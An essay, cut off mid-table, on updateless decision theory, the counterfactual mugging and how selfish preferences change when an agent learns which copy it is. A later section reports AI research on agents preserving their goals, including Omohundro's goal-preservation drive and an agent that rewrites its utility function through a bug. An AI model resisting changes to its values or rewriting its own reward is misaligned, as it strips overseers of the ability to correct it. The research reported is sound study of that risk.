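# Rewinding Selfish Values or Fixing Them in a Utility Function

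## Why selfish preferences are hard to fit into a decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. The agent usually has a probability for each way the world might be and a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is.

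A utility function over worlds assigns a number to each complete way the world could be, and that number doesn't depend on who is evaluating it. Many preferences fit this form well. Someone who wants fewer children to die of malaria can rank worlds by the number of deaths, and anyone else with the same preference would arrive at the same ranking. Selfish preferences fit less easily. If Ann and Ben both want the last seat on a bus, both would say "I want the seat", but they would rank the world where Ann gets it and the world where Ben gets it in opposite orders. Their shared statement determines a ranking only once we specify who "I" refers to.

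A preference is indexical if it can be stated only with words such as "I", "here" or "now". A selfish preference is an indexical preference for one's own welfare over that of others, including any copies of oneself. Two exact duplicates could agree on every fact about the world and still want different things from it.

Ann can replace "I" with "Ann" and rank worlds by how Ann fares. That works as long as she knows she is Ann. But some decision theories require her to settle her choices before she knows who or where she is, and then it is much less clear how she should write down her preferences.

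### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

The textbook way to use an observation is to update on it and then choose. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, calls this naive decision theory. The agent multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of what it has seen, rescales the results to sum to one, and takes the act with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities.

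The alternative is to choose a policy, a complete plan of what to do after every possible observation. The agent chooses the policy that is best according to its starting probabilities. When it makes an observation, it takes the action the policy assigns to that observation, and it never revises those probabilities.

An agent that doesn't update usually still learns from experience, because its plan can specify different responses to different experiences. Wei Dai, who first proposed this kind of decision theory, gave an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls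 is to state the share of red among the balls that remain: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on. An agent that updates would state the same numbers.

According to AlephNeil's analysis, the two methods can give different results when the agent forgets where it has been, or when something else in the world responds to what the agent would do in a situation, even if that situation never arises.

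Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should carry out the policy that was best by its starting probabilities, whatever it has since observed. Dai pictured the agent as a program and the universe as a larger program that calls it. The agent may be unsure which program the universe is, so it has preferences over the execution histories of all the candidates, an execution history being the full record of how a program runs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put the rule into a compact form. Let f be a policy, let E be a set of histories with one for each candidate universe, let U(E) be the utility of that set, and let M(f, E) be the probability that these histories would come about if the agent's policy were f. Then the expected utility of the policy is

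EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible E.

The agent finds the policy f* that maximizes this sum and, on receiving an observation X, returns f*(X). It uses the observation only in that last step. If the agent's preferences about one candidate universe do not depend on what happens in another, the sum reduces to the familiar one in which each universe's probability is multiplied by the utility of its history.

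This is Dai's revised version of the rule. In the 2009 original, the agent also used its starting probabilities, but it chose its output for one observation at a time. LessWrong's reference entry on UDT describes a case where this goes wrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers each result separately might choose $10 on heads because it expects to choose $10 on tails. If it compares whole policies instead, it chooses $20 on both and gets $20.

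In this formula, M must describe every way the world depends on the agent's policy, including through the behaviour of anyone who predicts the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of that dependence. Selfishness causes a problem in the other factor, U, which would remain even if M were perfect.

### The counterfactual mugging

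In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov devised the standard case in which updating and policy choice lead to different actions. Omega is an imaginary being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies. It tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you are the kind of person who pays on tails. You did not know about the arrangement beforehand.

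| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figure in the last column is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. An agent that updates on tails doesn't use this figure. It gives the heads world a probability of zero, compares a loss of $100 with no loss, and refuses to pay. Nesov also ruled out the usual other reasons to pay. The coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of the quantum multiverse, so almost no copies of the agent in other branches receive the prize. Omega will never return, so the agent cannot benefit from a reputation for paying.

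An agent that follows UDT pays. Dai modelled the case as a short program in which the agent begins with $100. Paying leaves the agent with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads (using Nesov's naming of the sides), an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The expected cost of the paying policy is $50, so paying is still better with a fallible Omega if a disposition to pay raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

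Nesov's readers disagreed about whether to pay. One argued that if you want, before the toss, to be someone who pays, then you should pay when asked. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so the even odds are gone and paying now cannot get you the $10,000. Both got the arithmetic right, but they differed on whether the viewpoint before or after the toss should govern the choice. A third reader imagined an opposite being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If exactly one of the two will appear, then with Nesov's sums paying is the better policy as long as the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33 per cent (4,950 divided by 14,950). The right policy therefore depends on the starting probabilities, as one would expect of a theory that keeps using them even after new evidence arrives.

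Suppose an updating agent hears of the deal before the toss and can rewrite its own way of choosing. It can foresee that it will refuse to pay on tails, so its present design is worth $0 to it, while a design that pays is worth $4,950. It would therefore rewrite itself, and if it values every dollar equally, it would give up to $4,950 for the chance to do so. This means the agent lacks reflective consistency, the property of not wanting to rewrite one's own way of choosing even if one could. LessWrong's *Reflective Decision Theory* treats this lack as a form of regret about one's own decision procedure, and points out that it matters most for an artificial agent with access to its own source code, since such an agent can act on the regret.

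Soares and Fallenstein's second example is an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. Someone is about to duplicate this agent and have the two play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the duplication, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the duplication, it declines, because it now regards the other's choice as independent of its own. Soares and Fallenstein stress that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and only its way of working out consequences changes. A selfish agent, by contrast, can be unstable because its preferences themselves change.

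### Dai's three designs for a selfish agent

Dai wrote about selfishness in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), two years after his first post on UDT. He said that building selfish machines was probably a bad idea, but he was interested in the subject because people seem to care about themselves more than about others. He asked how one would program an agent with selfish values and found three ways to do it.

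An agent's utility can depend on its perceptions alone, as in AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that no computer could run. AIXI predicts its next inputs by weighing all the programs that might have produced its past ones, and it acts to get the most reward through its input channel. It is selfish because what happens to others matters to it only if it shows up in its own inputs. One of Dai's readers thought human selfishness could be explained the same way, since each of us is connected only to our own nervous system. Dai replied that this was the same perception-based design and had all the same difficulties.

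Alternatively, the agent may have a fixed utility function over worlds, as in UDT, that includes from the agent's creation a description detailed enough to single out that agent. This is like Ann writing "Ann" instead of "I".

Another option is a utility function that ranges over worlds and changes as the agent learns. In Dai's version, the agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. After a lifetime of observations, it cares about hardly anyone else. This narrowing can be described in terms of care weights, which are how much a given person or possible world counts in an agent's choices.

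Dai holds that the perceptual agent and the narrowing agent are not reflectively consistent, because both refuse the counterfactual mugging. The narrowing agent refuses even though it is a variant of UDT and never updates its probabilities. Before the toss, it gives the person in the heads world and the person in the tails world a weight of 1 each, so paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After it sees tails, the weight of the person in the heads world falls to 0, because nobody there has made that observation. Paying is now worth 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −$50, against $0 for refusing. The agent still gives heads a probability of one half, but it no longer cares about the person who would get the $10,000.

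Commenters on the post disputed the claim about the perceptual agent at length. One proposed a version of AIXI with only two hypotheses, a heads environment and a tails environment, each with probability one half. When this agent is told that the coin fell tails, it assigns all its probability to the tails environment and keeps its money. Another reader had once held the same view but had come to doubt it. He argued that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate sequences of observations, and they need not correspond to the two worlds of the story. Many programs generate sequences ending in "tails", and AIXI's choice depends on how it distributes probability among them. Somebody must also have explained the whole arrangement to AIXI, and the programs that fit this explanation might be ones on which paying is the better act.

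Another commenter thought the answer depended entirely on the reward. An AIXI that maximises revenue in its own timeline refuses, and one that maximises revenue across all its copies pays. Someone objected that AIXI has no notion of its copies, because it is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses, so it cannot find itself in the worlds it models. When pressed, the commenter conceded that he had oversimplified and that AIXI's behaviour here depends on exactly how the problem and AIXI are specified. Nobody settled the matter, so it is safest to read Dai's verdict on the perceptual design as applying to simple agents that discard every hypothesis their observations contradict.

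Dai gave a better argument than the mugging when a reader asked whether it was the only objection to the perceptual design. Suppose someone is about to duplicate an egoist, and one of the two resulting people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If the egoist expects an even chance of becoming either one, a policy of taking is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to it, and a policy of giving is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it instead counts both successors in full, the values are 1 and 2. Either way, it hopes the chooser will give. But after the duplication, the chooser is still an egoist and gets 1 unit from taking and nothing from giving, so it takes. The original can foresee this, so it would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent before the duplication.

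This case does not require Omega, and the benefit the chooser gives up goes to a person who actually exists, so one cannot dismiss the case because the heads world never happened. The chooser also cannot reason, as one might in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that the other copy will choose the same way, because the other copy has no choice to make. The narrowing agent fails here too, because once one copy sees something the other does not, each has a care weight of zero for the other.

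An agent with a fixed utility over worlds avoids these problems because its ranking of outcomes does not change. Dai objected that human selfishness cannot have begun this way, because we are not born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains. One commenter doubted that such a description is necessary. A file offset in a computer's memory leads to the right data because it stays in the same machine as the data, and a goal might similarly lead to whichever person has it. Dai thought it plausible that people are perceptual or narrowing agents, or that they once were and have since changed themselves into agents with fixed utilities.

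### Freeze, rewind or keep changing

Dai returned to the subject in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), which lists the open problems that UDT brought to light. One of the first is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Dai wrote that UDT avoids this problem only through an implicit assumption in the "type signature" of its utility function, meaning the kinds of input the function accepts and the kind of output it returns. In McAllister's formula, U accepts a set of histories and returns a number. It has no second input to specify which person in those histories is the agent, so it cannot represent an agent's wish for things for "me". Humans seem to have such wishes, and Dai asked what they should do about them.

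A commenter correctly noted that values without any indexical element are also reflectively inconsistent if the agent updates. Someone who would give every dollar to a malaria charity and who updates on tails will also refuse Omega, and would have wished beforehand to be built differently. This agent becomes unstable by revising its probabilities, while the narrowing agent reaches the same instability by revising its care weights. UDT blocks the first revision with an argument about policies, and the second cannot occur because UDT has no step where care weights could change.

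Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, was less troubled. In her reply to the 2023 post, she compared selfishness among copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers $200 to $100 a week sooner when both are a year away, but loses that preference as the dates approach. She suggested that both are conflicts between selves, who are separated by time in discounting and by place in the case of copies. Such conflicts may well be part of human psychology, but she would expect rational agents to resolve them by bargaining among themselves. The comparison is apt because "now" is an indexical word, as "I" is. But it leaves open what terms the selves should agree on when one of them may already know how the coin landed.

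Dai's 2011 post ends with two ways an agent might respond to having values that change with its observations. The first is freezing, in which the agent writes its present preferences and care weights into a utility function that later observations cannot change. Dai observed that an artificial agent would judge its way of choosing by that same way of choosing. A narrowing AI, whose observations narrow whom it cares about, would therefore conclude that freezing best served its current values. Humans also appeal to something that Dai called "normativity" or "philosophy" and admitted to finding mysterious. By that standard, a person might decide that it was a mistake ever to have let observations alter his values. He would then want the second response, rewinding, which means returning to the values he had, or would have had, before those observations. A narrowing agent that rewinds to before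 its first observation cares about everyone, so it is no longer selfish.

The answers lead to different acts in the mugging. If a narrowing agent freezes its values just after seeing tails, the heads world stays at a weight of zero and the agent keeps its $100, though it will pay in any similar game whose coin has not yet landed. If it rewinds its values to before the toss, it pays. If it does neither, it refuses now and in every later game, though before each toss it wishes it were going to pay. Dai did not dismiss this last option, suggesting that someone might keep a decision theory that looks irrational simply because they value having a way of choosing that is not too alien. He said he did not know whether we should freeze our selfish values, rewind them or let them keep changing.

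## How learning who you are changes what you want

Dai introduced the narrowing agent as one way to program a selfish machine. Paul Christiano, who works on aligning AI with human interests, thinks his own preferences narrow in much the same way. In *Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency* (2022), he argues that this change feels so natural that people do not notice the inconsistency. He also thinks much of the apparent disagreement between agents who update and agents who follow UDT is a difference in what they want.

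### The midnight creature and the bell

Christiano begins with a creature that pursues its goals rationally each day but gets entirely new goals at midnight. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday joy and happiness. On Monday it would like to stop the change, because it foresees that its successor will abandon the art. But on Tuesday it makes no mistake by working for happiness, and having the same cells as Monday's creature gives it no reason to return to Monday's projects. Christiano thinks the choice between calling this one agent and calling it a series of agents is only a choice of wording.

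The creatures of different days might still help each other. If Tuesday's creature thinks Monday's creature predicted its behaviour and made preparations based on that prediction, it might repay the favour. When a reader questioned this, Christiano agreed that this reasoning would persuade only agents who follow UDT or who suspect they exist in someone's imagination. It would also apply equally to two unrelated creatures in the same position.

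He then argues that he is a creature of this kind. At 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a bell will ring at 8, and he is indifferent between the Paul in the world with the bell stubbing his toe and the Paul in the silent world stubbing his. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would strongly prefer that the Paul in the silent world stub his toe. The obvious reply is that only his beliefs have changed. He wanted to avoid a stubbed toe all along, and now he knows which world is real.

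The next version is meant to block that reply. Someone duplicates Paul at 7 a.m. and takes the copies to two different cities. The bell will ring in only one city, but both copies exist, so hearing it doesn't show that either is unreal. Until 8 o'clock neither copy knows which city he is in, and each is indifferent between his own happiness and the other's. The copy who hears the bell then starts to favour himself. It is natural to give each copy even odds of being in either city. Schwarz (2025) discusses a related case in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, where your evidence makes it very probable that there are two live copies of your brain. He sets out three assumptions that together make it about 50 per cent likely that you are not the one in a vat.

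Christiano goes back to the moment before the duplication to answer the objection that Paul always cared about himself and was unsure which copy he was. At that point, Paul knows there will soon be two of him, one in each city, and he cares about both. An hour later, one of them hears a bell and cares only about himself. The earlier Paul was not mistaken about anything or unsure which of two existing people he was, so Christiano concludes that Paul's preferences must have changed between the copying and the bell.

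Suppose someone offers to spare the copy in the silent city 2 units of pain if the copy in the city with the bell suffers 1 unit.

| When Paul considers the offer | Weight on the bell-city copy | Weight on the silent-city copy | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duplication | 1 | 1 | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| At 7:30, not knowing his city | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.5 + 1 = +0.5 |
| At 8:01, after hearing the bell | 1 | 0 | −1 |

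He accepts the first two times and refuses the third. Dai's egoist, who was about to be duplicated, faced the same conflict. The middle row also shows that duplication alone doesn't set the copies against each other. As long as neither knows which one he is, they still agree with the original about the offer.

Christiano describes this change as a fact about Paul and doesn't claim that every rational agent must go through it. He can imagine minds that care equally about all creatures, or about all the nearby possible copies of themselves.

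### The empty box

Newcomb's problem is a well-known puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted your choice. Christiano uses a version with transparent boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. The big box holds $10,000 if a very accurate predictor thinks you would leave the small box whatever you saw in the big one, and otherwise it is empty. You look at both boxes and then decide whether to take the small one as well as the big one. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the possible policies lead to these results:

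| Policy | Big box contains | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box whatever it sees | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Take the small box only if the big one is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Take the small box only if the big one is full | $0 | $0 |
| Take the small box whatever it sees | $0 | $1,000 |

One reader thought the third policy showed that such a predictor was impossible, since the agent could always do the opposite of what it predicted. Another pointed out that the predictor only has to predict what the agent would do in each of the two situations. The contrary agent would take the small box if it saw that the big box was full, so the predictor leaves the big box empty and has made no error.

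Now suppose you see that the big box is empty, and you want money only to spend on yourself. You can leave with $1,000 or nothing. You should take the $1,000 under both causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes you should expect if you learn that you will do it. Yet before looking, you would have wanted to commit to leaving the small box. An evidential decision theorist could have got the $10,000 by keeping their eyes closed, so the information has negative value for them.

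Christiano thinks you are in the same position as the creature at midnight. Before you look, you care about every version of yourself in proportion to its probability. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a policy of always leaving the small box is worth 0.99 × 10,000 = $9,900 to you, and a policy of always taking it is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000 = $1,100. Once you see the empty box, you stop caring about the versions of yourself who saw a full one, so leaving the small box is worth nothing and taking it is worth $1,000. Your preferences changed because you learned something, whereas the creature's changed because time passed.

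A reader noticed that this account needs a correction. If you leave the small box after seeing an empty big one, nobody who sees a full box gets any richer. Your disposition to leave it only makes it more likely that a version of you who sees a full box will exist. Those other versions therefore don't obviously gain anything from you, unless they care about having come to exist. The conflict with your earlier self is clearer, because that self wanted the future with the full box. Christiano had acknowledged that preferences about one's own existence would complicate the case, but he thought the basic result still held.

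Your earlier self had good reason to prevent the change in what you want, but Christiano doubts that this gives you much reason to leave the $1,000 now, just as Tuesday's creature has no special reason to make art. He would keep his concern for his copies if he could fix it in place before losing it, but he sees no particular need to recover concerns he has already lost.

### Whether Paul always wanted the same thing

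Anyone who thinks Paul's preferences stayed the same needs to explain how two people can share a want that sets them against each other, as Ann and Ben do over the last seat on the bus. David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) gives a general account of such wants. It describes two gods who know everything about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but nothing more about what their world is like. The same is true of desire. Both gods could want this world to be the real one, and if one of them also wanted to be the god with the manna, he would want something more without wanting the world to be any different.

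A centred world, which is a possible world with a person and a time marked in it, can represent what is missing here. Lewis took the idea from W. V. Quine, who had marked a point in space and time. Quine imagined a cat that is running from a dog and wants to reach a roof. One world might contain both a cat like this on a roof and an identical cat in a dog's jaws. The cat wants the centred version of that world that marks the first cat, and fears the version that marks the second. A utility function over centred worlds therefore takes the marked person and time as an extra input, which the utility function in UDT lacks.

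We can use this function to describe the bell's effect without any change of preference. Let the utility of a centred world be the welfare of the marked person from the marked time on. At 7:30 each copy gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible markers. After hearing the bell, he gives probability 1 to being in the bell city and 0 to the other. These probabilities equal the weights in the last two rows of the table, so they lead to the same choices. We can't tell from the copy's choices whether 1/2 is his probability of being a certain person or how much he cares about that person, because the calculation multiplies the two.

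Lewis thought that decision theory needed "very little" change to work with centred worlds. He also gave an example of a desire that stays the same as one's position changes. While he is still reading graduate admissions files, he wants the job to be over, meaning that he wants to be located after the end of admissions. On Wednesday evening, when the job is done, he will want the same thing and will have it.

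The first row of the table is harder to explain this way. Before the duplication, Paul knows exactly where the marker is, so uncertainty about which copy he is can't explain his concern for both. Christiano sees no reason to believe there is a hidden fact about which copy Paul will become, and such a fact probably wouldn't help. Lewis considered a similar proposal, in which the two gods could swap places without changing any of the world's qualities. He answered that a god could know which of these worlds was real and still wonder which mountain he was on. Similarly, if Paul learned beforehand that he would become the copy in the bell city, both copies would remember learning it, and each would still have to ask whether he was Paul or the other one.

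A better way to keep the idea of a constant want is to let the utility function count the welfare of everyone who continues the marked person's life. Before the duplication that includes both copies, and afterwards it includes only the copy with the marker. This single function gives the values in all three rows. But it is easy to keep a function constant when it can depend on a time. We could write a function that values art when the marker is on Monday and happiness when it is on Tuesday, and then claim that the midnight creature never changes its goals. Hardly anyone would accept that description, so the constancy of the function can't show by itself that Paul's preferences stayed the same.

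The description in terms of Paul's own welfare does have an advantage over the one we gave the creature. It gives both copies a single, simple want, which they would describe in the same words. It also explains why either copy would do what the other does if they changed places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses an example from the philosopher John Perry to make a similar point about belief. Two hikers both believe that a bear is attacking John, but John curls into a ball and his companion runs for help. We can't explain the difference if we leave out what each believes about himself.

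But saying that Paul "only learned" which person he was isn't quite accurate. Before 7 a.m. he is certain that nobody has duplicated him yet, and by 7:30 that is no longer true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the standard rule for learning from evidence can never lower a certainty, so it can't describe beliefs about one's own place in time. Someone who is sure at 11:30 that it is not yet noon, for example, must later give up that certainty. The rule does cover the moment when a copy hears the bell and his credence goes from 1/2 to 1. To cover the duplication as well, a theory needs another rule for what happens when the marker moves, and it may need one for utilities as well as for beliefs.

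Christiano regards the whole dispute as a matter of words. He says that either his preferences change, or they stay fixed but refer to a "real me" whose meaning changes. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he also agreed that the disagreement over updatelessness is largely semantic. He seems to be right about the bell for the purposes of decision theory. On either description, Paul accepts the offer before the duplication and refuses it after the bell, and he would have wanted to stop himself from refusing. Neither description yields a ranking of plain worlds that holds throughout. The two descriptions do differ as accounts of psychology, and the constant want better explains why the copies behave alike.

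### Other people and other worlds

In the version with two cities, Paul stops caring about a man who exists, while in the version with one city he stops caring about a world that turned out not to be actual. These changes are easy to mistake for one because a selfish person who hears the bell makes both, but someone who is not selfish can make one without the other.

Christiano shows this by replacing the stubbed toe with dollars. Suppose Paul would spend any extra money on improving the world, say by giving it to charity. If there were two copies of him in two cities, he would pay $1 for the other to receive $2, and he would still pay after hearing the bell and learning which copy he is. The other Paul can give the money away just as well, so charity gets $1 more.

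In the version with one city, a bell may or may not ring. Suppose that, as in the counterfactual mugging, Paul pays $1 if the bell rings and his counterpart would have received $2 if it had stayed silent. At 7 a.m. this arrangement is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 to charity. After the bell has rung, Paul must decide whether he still cares about the people in the silent world. Paying is still worth $0.50 if he does, but otherwise it just costs charity money. Christiano thinks a rational mind could choose either, though most people are somewhat inclined to care only about the people in this world. For some, it matters whether the bell depended on chance, so that copies of them elsewhere might have got the other result, or on a fact of logic they hadn't yet worked out.

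| Agent, after hearing the bell | Pays $1 to give the copy in the other city $2 | Pays $1 to give the counterpart in the silent world $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish Paul | No | No |
| Altruist who cares only about the actual world | Yes | No |
| Altruist who still cares about both worlds | Yes | Yes |
| Agent who cares about one copy in every world it might have been in | No | Yes |

The second agent no longer cares about the world that isn't actual, but it cares about existing people as much as before. The fourth still cares about the world that isn't actual, but it cares less about existing people than before. Christiano doesn't discuss the fourth agent, but its preferences are consistent.

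The second agent's values may not have changed. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, observes that people have preferences about worlds in which they don't exist. Many of us would prefer the Axis to lose the Second World War even if that meant we were never born. We keep this preference after learning how the war ended, and it still affects what we regret and celebrate. In the same way, the altruist can keep a fixed ranking of worlds and refuse to pay only because he updates, like the malaria donor who refuses Omega. A plain utility function over worlds is enough to represent his values. Nolan meant the observation as an objection to Lewis, because a centred world must have someone at its centre, and these preferences are about worlds where the person who has them doesn't exist. Centred worlds thus seem to fit selfish desires better than many unselfish ones.

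The two altruists in the table can still act alike if the predictor works by running detailed simulations. Three people then face the boxes. Two are simulated, one seeing the big box full and the other seeing it empty, and the third is outside the simulations. Christiano says a selfish person who sees an empty box will still take the small box with $1,000, since there is a 50 per cent chance that he is the one outside. A reader objected that these odds depend on what he does. If his policy is always to leave the small box, a perfect predictor fills the big one, and anyone who sees it empty must be in a simulation. The objection is correct, but it doesn't change the selfish person's choice. Taking the small box gives him an even chance of a real $1,000, which is worth $500 on average, and leaving it gives him nothing.

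If an altruist is in the simulation, leaving the small box gets the person outside $10,000, and taking it gets that person only $1,000. The person outside exists, so the altruist has a reason to leave the box even if he cares only about the actual world. But he has to assume something about why someone is simulating him. One reader suggested a predictor that fills a box only for people who would take the $1,000. That would give the altruist a reason to take it, much as No-mega gives people a reason to refuse Omega.

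Christiano notes that one could take this line of thought to an extreme. Whenever it matters what you would do if you saw something, you could suppose that you are the version of yourself in somebody's hypothetical, and then you would never really rule out any world by observing it. For someone who believes this and has no indexical preferences, causal decision theory, evidential decision theory and UDT all lead to the same decisions. Christiano's own view is somewhere in between. He gives weight to worlds he thinks don't exist, partly because he isn't sure whether those worlds don't exist or his own doesn't. He believes this keeps his altruistic preferences roughly stable as he learns more, but he doesn't think it does the same for his selfish ones.

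## Fixing present preferences in the utility function

At 7:30 in Christiano's story, Paul cares about both copies of himself, and he can foresee that neither copy will care about the other after 8 o'clock. If he could write his present concern into a utility function that nothing he hears can change, he would have a good reason to do so, judged by his present values. He judges the future by what he cares about now, and successors who care about the same things will do more for them than successors who don't. This argument doesn't require his present values to be better than the later ones, only that he is using them when he decides.

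The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that, for this reason, any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals. Bill Hibbard proved a version of the claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out which agents it applies to. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest score.

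An agent that scores each later step by the utility function it will have at that step enters the command, since every step then gets the top score. An agent that scores the future by its present function, but ignores how the command would affect its later moves, is indifferent and might enter it by accident. If the agent uses its present function and also foresees what its altered self would do, it leaves the command alone, because a self that is content with any result would play worse chess. For this last agent, the value of doing an act a and handing control to a policy π′ is

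Q(a, π′) = E[u(next step) + γ × V(π′)].

Here E is the expected value, u is the agent's present utility function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. V(π′) is the value, also measured by u, of letting π′ choose from then on. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so if π′ would act worse than the present policy after even one of them, V(π′) is lower, and an agent that picks the best option won't choose π′. Such an agent therefore keeps acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself.

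*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind this result. The agent evaluates the future by its current utility function, it can predict how a change to itself will affect its later policy, and the utility function doesn't itself reward such changes. The third assumption excludes some selfish people, because someone who wants his later self to have whatever that self turns out to want has no reason to fix his present preferences.

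Everitt and colleagues add that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. They had in mind machines that learn what people value, in which wanting to stop learning would be a fault, but the same reasoning applies to a narrowing agent.

### When the present values are already a compromise

The argument so far applies equally to the midnight creature. On Monday it would fix its love of art in its utility function, and if that failed, it would fix its love of happiness on Tuesday. Each day's creature would gain and leave later ones worse off. In an exchange with Dai, Christiano gave a stronger argument that applies to Paul but not to the creature.

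Christiano was not sure that an agent should usually give up much to stop its preferences from changing, because its relations to its past and future copies are complicated. But he thought it relatively clear that an agent whose preferences are about to turn at random into A or B should give up something to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of A and B instead. After the bell, Paul will care only about the bell-city copy or only about the silent-city copy. An equal mixture of the two is concern for both copies, which Paul already has, so for him getting the mixture just means keeping his present preferences.

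Keeping the mixture can benefit both copies. Suppose each can spare the other 2 units of pain by suffering 1 unit himself. If each cares only about himself and treats the other's choice as independent, both refuse. If they keep the mixture, each values the act at +0.5, as at 7:30, so both accept. Each then ends up with −1 + 2 = +1, which is better even by the selfish standard he would otherwise have had. Monday's creature can't offer Tuesday's a similar benefit.

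Christiano had first described the aim as an efficient compromise among all the copies that branch off after the agent changes itself. Dai asked what there would be to compromise about, since copies whose preferences had stopped changing would all want the same thing. Christiano answered with the argument about A and B. He holds that the best compromise among the selves Paul would otherwise become is Paul's present preferences, so the compromise and the freeze are the same.

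One commenter agreed that freezing was a good idea but thought that mutual gains were only a small part of its benefits. When both sides can gain, the later selves are probably similar enough to cooperate without any change to their values, provided they follow evidential decision theory. The copy who hears the bell can reason that if he accepts, the other copy very likely accepts too, which makes accepting worth about +1 to him even if he is purely selfish. Freezing then makes a difference only when one copy can help and the other cannot.

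| Who can spare the other 2 units at a cost of 1 | Selfish copies who treat their choices as independent | Selfish copies who expect to choose alike | Copies who froze before the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies | Refuse: 0 and 0 | Accept: +1 and +1 | Accept: +1 and +1 |
| The bell-city copy only | Refuses: 0 and 0 | Refuses: 0 and 0 | Accepts: −1 and +2 |

In the bottom row, the copy who helps loses 1 unit and gets nothing back. The commenter described such cases as one-way transfers from versions of you who can easily help to versions who can easily benefit, at whatever exchange rate between them you now favour. Freezing also changes which versions are likely to exist, as with the full and empty boxes, and those versions may not care about that change.

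This reply weakens the claim that freezing benefits all the later selves more than it weakens the earlier self's reason for freezing. At 7:30 neither copy knows whether he will be the one who can help, and the one-way transfer is worth +0.5 to each of them. The reply also depends on the copies' decision theory. Causal decision theorists treat each other's choices as independent, so they would need to freeze to get even the gains in the top row.

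### What the agent has to fix

An agent might try to freeze only its list of goods. Ann could write down that her pleasure, health and money are good, assign a number to each, and resolve never to change the list. If she updates, she will still refuse Omega, because $10,000 in a world to which she gives no weight is worth nothing to her, however high a number she assigned to money.

Her calculation multiplies how good an outcome is for a person, how much that person counts, and how much the world containing the outcome counts. An observation that changes any of these can change her choice. If an agent fixes its goods and its weights on people but still updates on the coin toss, it will give up 1 unit so that a copy in the next room gets 2, but it will refuse to pay Omega. If it fixes its goods and its weights on worlds but lets its concern within each world shrink to one copy, it will pay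 Omega but give the copy in the next room nothing. To both help the copy and pay Omega, it must fix its goods and its care weights over people and worlds. It can still know that the coin came up tails while counting the heads world in choices that affect what happens there.

The theorem about the chess player doesn't guarantee this. The agent in it keeps its utility function but still updates on everything it has observed. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the changes an agent makes to itself cannot affect what it observes, which they consider reasonable if the environment has no access to the agent's internals. Omega violates this assumption because its payout depends on the kind of agent it faces. An updating agent can therefore keep its utility function and still want to change how it makes decisions.

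### A coin at eleven and a coin at one

Consider a narrowing agent that follows UDT apart from its shrinking care weights. At 11 o'clock it sees a coin land tails, and at noon it freezes. At 1 o'clock it sees a second coin land tails. Omega then comes to it twice with Nesov's usual terms, once about each coin. The coins could have landed in four ways:

| 11 o'clock coin | 1 o'clock coin | Starting probability | Care weight at noon | Result of paying over the first coin | Result of paying over the second coin |
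|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/4 | 0 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Heads | Tails | 1/4 | 0 | +$10,000 | −$100 |
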